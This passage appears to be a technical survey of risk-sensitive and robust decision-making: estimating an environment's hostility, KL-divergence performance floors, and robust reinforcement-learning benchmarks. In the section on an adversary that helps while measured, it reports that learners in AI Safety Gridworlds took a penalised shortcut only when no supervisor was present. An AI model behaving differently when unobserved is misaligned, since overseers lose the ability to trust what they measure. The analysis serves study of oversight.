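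Fear of a bad future and patience both increase saving, and in this model either can produce the same saving in every quarter. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* gives an example with numbers estimated from American data. A consumer with γ = 0.9971 and β = −10⁻⁷ (tiny because of the model's units of utility) has ζ = 1.0024 and saves like a trusting consumer with γ = 0.9995. The equivalence holds for every negative β down to a limit, below which the equations have no real solution.

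Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini therefore fitted the model to spending and investment with β fixed at zero, then worked out which pairs of β and γ would have fitted equally well. They used asset prices to choose among the pairs, because a patient consumer and a fearful one save the same amount, but the fearful one pays more for assets that hold their value when income falls. In QuantEcon's simulation, a feared shift of 0.10 standard deviations raises the largest available extra return per unit of standard deviation by about 0.10.

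Patience and distrust can lead to the same actions, so an observer who wants to infer β from behavior must either know the discount factor from another source or find a choice where the two lead to different actions. For example, a robot that returns to its charger early may value the distant future highly or may expect its battery to fail. Watching it recharge repeatedly won't distinguish these explanations, but offering it a spare battery might, because only a robot that expects its battery to fail has much use for a spare.

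QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* shows that risk aversion, false beliefs and fear of a wrong model can all enter prices through a factor of the same mathematical form. Prices can therefore show that investors weight bad outcomes more heavily than the nominal model does, but identifying the reason requires other evidence, such as surveys of what forecasters believe.

### Estimating an environment's attitude

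When β describes a real environment, its reactions are data. Ortega and colleagues had their agent learn β by Thompson sampling, a method that balances exploring and exploiting by acting on random draws from the agent's beliefs. Ortega and Legg describe the general version. The agent starts with a probability distribution over β and over the environment's default. In each round it

1. draws one value of β and one default from that distribution;
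2. plays the strategy that would be best if the draw were true;
3. observes the environment's move and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule.

The update uses the probability of the move given the agent's whole strategy, not only its action.

Suppose an agent faces one of the two-armed bandits described earlier. It knows the default puts the reward behind arm 2 with probability 0.6, and considers β = −1, 0 and 1 equally likely. It commits to arm 2 for ten rounds and finds the reward there four times. The probability of a reward under the three values of β is 0.36, 0.60 and 0.80, so Bayes' rule now gives them probabilities of 67, 31 and 1 per cent. In the next round the agent will probably draw β = −1 and randomise, but about a third of the time it will draw another value and pull arm 2 again. In the Gaussian bandits of Ortega and colleagues, the agent learned the true parameter very quickly.

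The example was easy because the agent knew the default. An agent that doesn't know it has to vary its strategy to tell a hostile reaction from an unlucky default. Let s be the probability with which the agent pulls arm 2. The bandit's best response then satisfies

log odds of the reward being behind arm 2 = b + β(2s − 1),

where b is the log odds under the default. This is a straight line with intercept b and slope β. Each strategy reveals one point on it, so two strategies are enough.

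Against the adversarial bandit with β = −1, an agent that chooses arms by coin flip for 100 rounds and plays arm 2 for another 100 can estimate β with a standard error of about 0.29. Playing arm 1 for 100 rounds and arm 2 for 100 reduces the error to 0.16, because the two strategies are further apart. However, the agent then collects about 45 fewer rewards than it would by flipping coins throughout, compared with 14 fewer in the first experiment. It loses more because the adversary exploits predictable strategies, which are also the most informative.

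Thompson sampling keeps the agent experimenting for as long as its remaining explanations lead to different strategies. This can free it from the trap described earlier, in which an agent that pulls arm 1 of a cooperative bandit has no reason to try arm 2. The agent's data could come from an indifferent bandit that favours arm 1 or from a helper with a default that favours arm 2. When the agent samples the second explanation, it commits to arm 2 and discovers the higher reward.

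### Estimating β from an opponent's moves

In two-player soft Q-learning, Grau-Moya and colleagues estimate β by maximum likelihood, choosing the β that makes the opponent's observed moves most probable. In the model, the opponent picks each move with probability proportional to exp(β × value of the move to the player). With those values held fixed, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to β is the value of the opponent's actual move minus the average value predicted under the current β. The estimate therefore rises when the opponent's moves are better for the player than predicted and falls when they are worse. After each interaction, the player takes one gradient step on β and also updates its table of values, which depend on β.

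In the grid game, the researchers set the player's α to 10 and generated data from opponents with β = 5 and β = −10. The estimate of β reached the right value in both cases from three starting guesses.

They also prove a bound on regret, the gap between how well the running estimates predict the opponent's moves and how well the best single β would have done in hindsight. Over R rounds of data, the total regret against a fixed opponent grows no faster than √R, so the average per round tends to zero. This bound guarantees good predictions, which is weaker than their conclusion that the method finds the right β. When the opponent's moves hardly affect the player, a wide range of β values predicts those moves equally well. If the opponent changes, the bound grows with the sum of the squared changes in the best-fitting β. If it changes by a fixed amount every round, this sum is proportional to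 R, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret tends to zero.

The method assumes that the opponent's default is uniform. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this a mild restriction, because a uniform default can still represent opponents of many strengths. The restriction matters when the aim is to tell hostility from bad luck, because the method attributes every departure from even odds to the opponent's attitude. For example, the indifferent bandit's default puts the reward behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. If the method assumes a uniform default instead, it gives β = 0.41 when the agent always pulls arm 2 and β = −0.41 when it always pulls arm 1.

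Some opponents do not fit any value of β. The estimate then converges to the value whose predicted policy is closest to the real one. Suppose an opponent steps left 90 per cent of the time out of habit. In some states a step to the left is worth 1 more to the player than a step to the right, and in the others it is worth 1 less. If the player visits both kinds of state equally often, the estimate is 0. With the same opponent, the estimate is 1.05 if 80 per cent of the player's visits are to states where the habit helps the player, and −1.05 if 80 per cent are to states where it hurts. Such an estimate describes the opponent only on the states the player has visited, and acting on it may take the player to other states.

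### Testing whether the strategy leaks

Ortega and Legg propose a test that needs no model of the environment's attitude. An indifferent environment's response may depend on the agent's action, but given that action, it should not depend on the strategy that produced it. The agent varies its strategy and estimates the mutual information between the strategy and the environment's response, given the action. A value above zero means that information about the private strategy is reaching the environment.

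For example, the agent plays 200 rounds against the adversarial bandit, choosing arms by coin flip in half of them and committing to arm 2 in the other half. When it pulls arm 2, the reward is there 60 per cent of the time if a coin chose the arm and 36 per cent if the agent had committed to it. The mutual information is 0.020 nats per round. For the indifferent bandit it is zero, and an estimate from 200 rounds would exceed 0.010 by chance only about one time in 20. The test doesn't distinguish a friendly bandit from an adversarial one, since both react to the agent's strategy. To tell them apart, the agent has to check whether it earned more or less when it was predictable.

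If the agent flips coins in the first hundred rounds and commits to an action in the next hundred, a bandit whose default drifts over time will seem to react to the change in strategy. Shuffling the two strategies at random removes this error. But if the agent switches every round, the test will detect an environment that reads the agent's code and reacts at once, and miss one that learns from past actions and reacts only after the agent has kept to a strategy for a while. The agent should therefore run the test with both short and long blocks of each strategy.

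### The friend-or-foe rooms

The friend and foe in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (by Leike, Martic and colleagues) learn from the agent's past choices. Each of the test's three rooms has two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In the green room, the friend predicts the agent's next choice, giving recent choices more weight, and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, the foe predicts in the same way but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. In the white room, the reward is in a random box.

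Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, training each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns a probability for each action, came close to the best possible result in all three rooms. Rainbow learns the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. It did well in the green and white rooms on most seeds. In the red room, it learned to walk into the wall repeatedly until a random move sent it left or right, which made its choice of box unpredictable. This worked until the training schedule had cut random moves to 1 per cent. The agent then became almost deterministic and performed poorly.

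The researchers trained a separate copy of each algorithm in each room, so each copy met only one attitude and could adapt to it by trial and error without having to detect it. The results are therefore little evidence of whether an agent could work out who had placed the reward in an unfamiliar room.

### An adversary that helps while it is being measured

All these estimates assume that the environment behaves the same way during and after the measurement. Ortega and Legg note that learning an attitude from repeated play needs an extra assumption of this sort, since their definition covers a single round. *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives the example of diesel cars that ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. It also includes an environment where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes. A2C and Rainbow were not designed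 to deceive anyone, but both learned from this difference in reward to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

Suppose a bandit acts as a helper with β = 1 for 1,000 rounds and then as an adversary with β = −2. The agent knows that the bandit's default puts the reward behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. It commits to arm 2 and earns 0.80 per round before the change and 0.17 after it. If the agent assumes that β is constant and fits one value to all the data, its estimate stays positive for 470 rounds after the change. An agent that allows for a sudden change does much better, because each adversarial round adds an average of 0.93 nats of evidence for a change. After five such rounds, the odds in favour of a change have grown about a hundredfold, and the agent has lost fewer than two rewards compared with choosing arms by coin flip.

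When stakes are small and repeated, pretending to help is a poor plan for an adversary. It gives the agent an extra 0.30 per round while it pretends, then recovers only 0.33 per round until the agent notices. Pretending becomes worthwhile if one later round is worth a thousand times as much as the others. The adversary can help until that round and then turn hostile, and its record up to that point is the same as a real helper's. No method of estimating β from that record can separate the two, so the agent needs other protection, such as limiting what it stakes on a single round or knowing what the other side wants.

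Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, so that the inspected party always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching. An agent can similarly take its measurements in randomly chosen rounds of ordinary play. This works only if the environment can't distinguish those rounds from the others, and an environment that reacts to the agent's private strategy may be able to.

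## What pessimism guarantees when the world differs from the model

Pessimism limits how much performance an agent can lose when the world differs from its model, even when the agent can't measure the difference. The limit takes a few lines to derive, and it holds whether the difference comes from a worn motor, a poor simulator or an opponent with hidden intentions.

### A floor under expected utility

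The identity behind the Donsker–Varadhan formula holds for any model p, so it also holds for the true world. Let D be the KL divergence of the true world from the nominal model. For negative β the identity becomes

E_true[U] = F(β) − D/|β| + D(true ‖ p\*)/|β|,

where F(β) is the certainty equivalent and p\* the tilted distribution. The last term is never negative, so

E_true[U] ≥ F(β) − D/|β|.

On average, the agent earns at least the value it computed from its model, minus 1/|β| for every nat of model error. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* gives the same bound in terms of costs. It treats 1/|β| as a robustness gain that the designer wants to minimize, as in H-infinity control.

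Take the gamble that pays 1 with a nominal chance of 0.6. At β = −1 it is worth 0.477, so if the true world lies 0.1 nats from the model, the floor is 0.377. A shift of that size can at worst lower the chance of winning to 0.378, so the bound is almost exact here. It is looser for other combinations:

| β | Floor at D = 0.01 | Floor at D = 0.1 | Floor at D = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.519 | 0.339 | −0.261 |
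| −1 | 0.467 | 0.377 | 0.077 |
| −2 | 0.361 | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| −10 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| True worst case | 0.530 | 0.378 | 0.166 |

The gamble can't return less than 0, so the entry of −0.261 guarantees nothing. Mild pessimism gives a good floor against small shifts but none against large ones. At β = −10, the floor is low even for small shifts and hardly changes as they grow. Kim and Sreenath (2026) build their method in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* on the fact that the highest floor over all negative β equals the true worst case. For D = 0.1, the highest floor occurs at β = −0.90.

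Small shifts matter more than one might expect, because the worst-case loss shrinks only with the square root of D. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) also proves this scaling. For this gamble, the worst-case loss is about 0.07 at D = 0.01 nats and 0.007 at D = 0.0001 nats, so reducing D a hundredfold reduces the loss only tenfold.

### Optimism gives only a ceiling

When β is positive, the last two terms of the identity change sign and the inequality reverses:

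E_true[U] ≤ F(β) + D/β.

At β = 1 the agent values the gamble at 0.709, and with D = 0.1 its true value can be at most 0.809. The same shift could also lower the true value to 0.378, and the optimist's calculation doesn't rule this out. If the alternative were a sure 0.65, the optimist would gamble and could do 0.27 worse on average. Kataoka and colleagues make the same point when they describe this sign of the parameter as tolerating worst-case scenarios.

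The agent can still use the ceiling to rule out options. If the safe option were worth 0.85, the agent would know that no shift of 0.1 nats could make the gamble better.

### The argument for safety

A designer who wants to rely on the floor has to argue roughly as follows.

1. The true world is within D nats of the nominal model, and D/|β| is small compared with what is at stake.
2. The nominal model gives some probability to everything that can happen.
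3. The bound on D covers the whole run, so errors do not accumulate beyond it.
4. The utility U measures what the designer cares about.
5. Therefore the agent's average performance, by the designer's own standard, is at least F(β) − D/|β|.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it concerns an average, so any single run can still end in disaster. Each premise also fails in ordinary examples.

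### Small errors with a large divergence

A small physical error can produce a large divergence if the model assumes little noise. Suppose a robot arm's model predicts that the hand lands on target with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 mm, but the real hand, with the same random error, lands on average 5 mm to the left. For Gaussian noise the divergence is the squared drift divided by twice the variance, which is 12.5 nats. At β = −1 the floor drops by 12.5 units of utility, even if 5 mm makes no difference to the task. If the standard deviation were 100 mm, the same drift would give a divergence of only 0.00125 nats.

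The designer also usually doesn't know D. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) argues that robust reinforcement learning has to choose a set of possible worlds in advance, which assumes that somebody knows the structure or size of the shift. Calibration by detection errors finds how large a mistake could have gone unnoticed in the existing data, but it can't bound changes that happen after the data were collected, such as a new floor covering.

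### Outcomes the model rules out

*Dynamic Programming* (2024) states the duality formula only for alternatives that give zero probability to every event to which the nominal model gives zero probability. For any other alternative, D is infinite, so the floor is minus infinity.

Suppose that in one round in a hundred, the agent loses 100 on the gamble to an unforeseen fault. The gamble's true average payoff is then −0.41. At β = −1 the agent still values the gamble at 0.477, and even at β = −∞ it values it at 0, the worst payoff in the model. More pessimism doesn't help, because the imagined opponent can only reweight outcomes already in the model.

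The usual remedy is to give strange events a little probability. If the nominal model gives the fault one chance in a million, D is 0.082 nats, and at β = −0.1 the floor is −0.46, close to the truth. But the designer has to think of the fault first, and a more negative β makes the agent overreact to it. At β = −1 the agent values the gamble at −86, although its model still gives the fault only one chance in a million.

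### Errors that add up

A robot receives a payoff of 1 if it takes 100 steps without falling, and 0 otherwise. The model puts the chance of a fall at 0.1 per cent per step, but the true chance is 1 per cent. The divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, yet the true chance of finishing is 0.37, compared with 0.90 under the model. Over the whole run, D is 0.89 nats, counting later steps only if the robot is still standing. At β = −1 the floor is below zero, which is uninformative because the payoff can't be negative. At β = −2.8 the floor is 0.36, close to the true value but far below the model's prediction.

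A planner that applies the exponential at every step faces a similar problem. If each step's transition is within d nats of the model, the floor on one step's value drops by d/|β|, and with a discount factor γ these losses add up to at most

d / (|β|(1 − γ)).

At γ = 0.99, β = −1 and d = 0.014, the loss is 1.4. That leaves no guarantee for a task whose only reward is 1 at the end, but it matters little for a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step and could total 100. For the long-run average cost of an endless task, *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) proves a bound that depends on the divergence per step, so the loss doesn't grow with time. Accumulation does the most harm in long tasks where a single mistake at any step ruins the whole result.

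### A wrong goal

The lower bound applies to the utility the designer wrote down. Pessimism about dynamics doesn't correct a mistake in that utility, and it can make the consequences worse. The robot has three routes across the tiled floor, and it takes the long way round once β is below about −3.6. Suppose this route crosses wet concrete, which the designer forgot to include in the utility. At β = −2 the robot takes the middle way and does no harm. Lowering β to −4 makes it safer from chance tiles, but it then ruins the concrete every time.

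*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark result of this kind, in which pessimism helped once the learner had been given the constraint it needed to respect. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, and the benchmark separately measured how hard it pushed against the limits of its joints. One learner trained on randomly varied friction, masses and delays, with a reward that did not penalise reaching those limits. It scored 99.6 per cent on the task but exceeded the joint-limit budget in every episode. Another learner, which received the limit as a constraint and was pessimistic about breaking it, did equally well on the task and stayed within the budget in 84 per cent of episodes.

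*Learning-Based Robust Control* (Jesawada, Russo and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to some errors in the cost. It adds the running cost to the robot's state, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, so that an error in the cost can be treated as an error in the transitions. The guarantee then covers any error of up to Δ per step if the KL budget grows by Δ²/(2σ²). This helps when the designer can measure a cost only roughly, but not with the wet concrete, because the designer hasn't thought of that harm and so wouldn't set a Δ for it.

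### Robots with biased models

The methods may work even when their premises fail, so experimental results also matter. *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called DR-FREE on small wheeled rovers. "Free energy" here is the expected cost plus the KL divergence of the robot's behaviour from a reference. For each state and action, DR-FREE finds the largest free energy that any model within a KL budget could produce, then makes actions whose worst-case free energy is high less probable.

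The rover had to cross a 3 m by 2 m area to a goal without hitting obstacles. Its model came from corrupted data, in which each recorded position was off by a tenth of the rover's previous position. DR-FREE reached the goal in every experiment. The same kind of agent without the KL budget crashed unless the shortest path was clear. When the researchers gave the rover a correct model, it succeeded even with a budget of zero, which supports their view that the model's bias caused the crashes.

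The comparison with MaxDiff, a learning method that rewards wide exploration, is weaker. MaxDiff reached the goal every time with well-chosen settings, but the researchers made the direct comparison at a planning horizon of two steps, where MaxDiff did worst. In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk forward. It fell or otherwise failed in 20 per cent of episodes with MaxDiff, 6 per cent without the KL budget, and none with DR-FREE.

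These results aren't evidence that the floor protected the rover. A metre from the centre, the corrupted data put the rover 10 cm off. If the model's noise matched the rover's, that is an error of about 5 nats per step, at 30 steps a second. DR-FREE's budget could reach 100 nats, which was enough to cover this error, but a worst case over so many models gives almost no guarantee. The researchers also set the budget by the distance from the predicted position to the goal, rather than by the model's error, so it added an incentive for the rover to head to the goal.

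Jesawada and colleagues combined DR-FREE with MaxDiff, so that the robot learns its model and costs as it goes. In 20 test runs of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the combination reached the target 18 times and MaxDiff alone 6 times. Both methods planned only one step ahead, which may again have handicapped MaxDiff. They also moved a policy from simulation to a real robot arm, which picked up a cube and lifted it over an obstacle without further training. They did not test another method on the real arm, so we can't tell how much the pessimism contributed.

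### Robust and ordinary learners compared

Kim and Sreenath's experiments have stronger baselines. Their method is pessimistic in two ways. A network predicts a suitable |β| for each state and action, and the learner trains more often in simulators where it performs badly, with each simulator weighted by the exponential of how poorly the learner scores there. In simulation, a drone had to carry a payload on a cable along a looping path. The test payload weighed 0.5 kg, twice the training maximum, on a cable twice as long, with random forces up to twice as strong.

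| Method | Error in familiar conditions (cm) | Error after the shift (cm) | Crashes after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with randomised training | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| Training on the worst simulators | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Training against a learned adversary | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

In familiar conditions, the new method was almost as accurate as plain PPO, while training on the worst simulators added 1.6 cm to the error and training against a learned adversary added 0.9 cm. The errors after the shift exclude runs that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look more accurate than they were. The paper bases the crash rates on 20 episodes, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 aren't whole numbers, so these rates are probably averages over several training runs.

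Chen and colleagues ran 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms through the same 220 disturbances in simulated walking, handling, navigation and driving, whereas authors usually test a new method on problems that suit it. On a scale where 100 is a fixed reference score for each task, the robust group led by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of shift but by only 5.1 at the most severe, where the agents most needed robustness.

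Part of this lead comes from better underlying learning algorithms, so Chen and colleagues also compared robust methods with the standard algorithms they build on. "Online" methods learn in a simulator, and "offline" methods learn from a fixed record.

| Kind of robust method | Gain over its base algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online, perturbs the training environment | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
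| Online, changes the learning rule | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, learns a model of the dynamics | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |
| Offline, alters the recorded data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |

The last two intervals include zero. Two of the three methods in the second row also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for their base algorithm, so the extra training may explain some of their gain. Methods did not reliably do best under the shift they were designed for. One that trained against false sensor readings also did best when the disturbance altered the robot's actions. When Chen and colleagues combined several shifts, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their normal scores.

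The most common precaution in robotics is domain randomisation, which trains an agent on many variants of a simulator. In this report's terms, it is a wide nominal model with β = 0, since the learner maximises its average over the variants. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three algorithms on 18 simulated tasks with five widths of randomisation. The two widest ranges covered all the shifted test conditions but did not consistently beat narrower ones. On a task where a finger spins an object, the narrowest range did well although every shifted test lay outside it. The study reports only the best training run for each setting, so it gives little evidence about reliability.

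*AgentRobustBench* (2026) finds a similarly uneven effect in language models that use software tools. For a model with 3 billion parameters, randomised training cut the loss of accuracy under perturbed rewards by 11.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the gap. It also cut the loss from runtime errors by 8.4 points, although no such errors occurred in training. It did not help in tests where the model had to choose between tools with the same name.

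### The price of caution

If the nominal model is right, pessimism reduces the agent's mean outcome, but only by a limited amount. Suppose the agent chooses the option with the highest F when another has the highest mean. The chosen option's mean is at least its own F, which is at least the other option's F. The agent therefore gives up at most the other option's mean minus its F, or about |β|/2 times that option's variance. At β = −1, this limit is 0.123 for the gamble, and the agent that takes a sure 0.5 instead gives up 0.1.

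Pessimism can also mean giving up useful help. Suppose a person offers to guide the robot across the floor, and with this help the robot reaches the goal (worth 1) 95 per cent of the time and falls into a hole (worth −1) otherwise. Accepting yields 0.90 on average, while the long way round yields 0.60. A robot with β below about −1.38 still refuses the offer. At β = −2, it plans as if the guide will fail three times in four.

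*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns of the same drawback in randomised training, where a policy that must be safe across very different robots may be slow and imprecise on the normal one. It advises measuring the important dynamics first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

Too much distrust can even make a robot reckless. When Shafiei and colleagues raised the rover's KL budget by half, the rover drove into an obstacle. The budget was smallest near the goal, so heading for the goal became the way to avoid ambiguity, and the obstacle hardly counted. Jesawada and colleagues multiplied the budget by different factors in a task where the arm had to move an object around obstacles, with five trials each:

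| Multiple of the default budget | Cost relative to the default | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 80% |
| 100 | 9.50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 56.8 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 148 | 0% |

A moderate budget nearly halved the cost compared with no budget, but it didn't improve the success rate, which was already 100%. A very large budget caused collisions in every trial.

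### Smaller sets and other distances

One way to avoid excessive caution is to distrust the model only as much as the data require. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) sizes its KL budget from the number of observations and proves a lower bound on the probability that the true distribution lies within it. Kim and Sreenath let the degree of pessimism vary with the state and action. They also show that the common shortcut of taking the worst of m simulated outcomes is too harsh, because it amounts to a budget of log m nats, which is 4.6 for a hundred samples, and in a continuous world the implied budget is infinite. But a state-dependent budget has to be large where the model is poor, and the rover's crash shows what can happen when the budget depends on something other than the model's error.

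Another reply changes the opponent's penalty. van Zutphen, Herceg and Antunes (2025), in *Beyond KL-divergence*, observe that planning for the very worst disturbance protects a system against events it will almost never meet. They split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. The weight h penalises the opponent for choosing outcomes that the nominal model considers unlikely (the cross-entropy), and the weight e rewards it for keeping its choice spread out (the entropy). In terms of utility, the opponent's distribution is then

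p(y) ∝ q(y)^(h/e) exp(−U(y)/e).

With h = e = 1/|β|, this is the usual tilted distribution. Raising h above e makes the opponent avoid rare events. In the crossing example, the robot falls into a hole once in a million times and receives a payoff of −1 instead of 1. With both weights at 0.1 (β = −10), the robot plans as if it had a 99.8 per cent chance of falling. Raising h to 0.2 while keeping e at 0.1 reduces that chance to 0.05 per cent.

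The change also alters the guarantee. Putting the true world into the opponent's problem, as before, gives a floor of

G − hD − (h − e) × entropy of the true world,

where G is the value the agent computes with the new penalty. Each nat of error now costs 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the true world's own randomness lowers the floor even if the model is perfect. For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, van Zutphen and colleagues recover a known H-infinity controller from the same family.

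KL divergence has the opposite weakness with rare events, because even a small budget lets their probability rise a long way. A budget of 0.01 nats can raise a probability from one in a million to about one in 640. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) therefore uses Rényi divergences to bound rare events and exponential costs. At order 2, in Dvijotham and Todorov's scaling, the same change has a divergence of 0.62 instead of 0.01, so it would exceed a small budget.

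The Wasserstein distance, which van Zutphen and colleagues mention as the basis of a similar method, measures how far probability has to move from one outcome to another. The arm whose hand lands 5 mm to the left is 5 mm from its model, however small its random error. The distance stays finite for outcomes that are impossible under the model, provided they are near possible ones. If utility changes by at most L per millimetre, the drift lowers utility by at most 5L. At the edge of a hole, though, utility can drop by 2 within a millimetre, which makes L too large for the bound to be useful.
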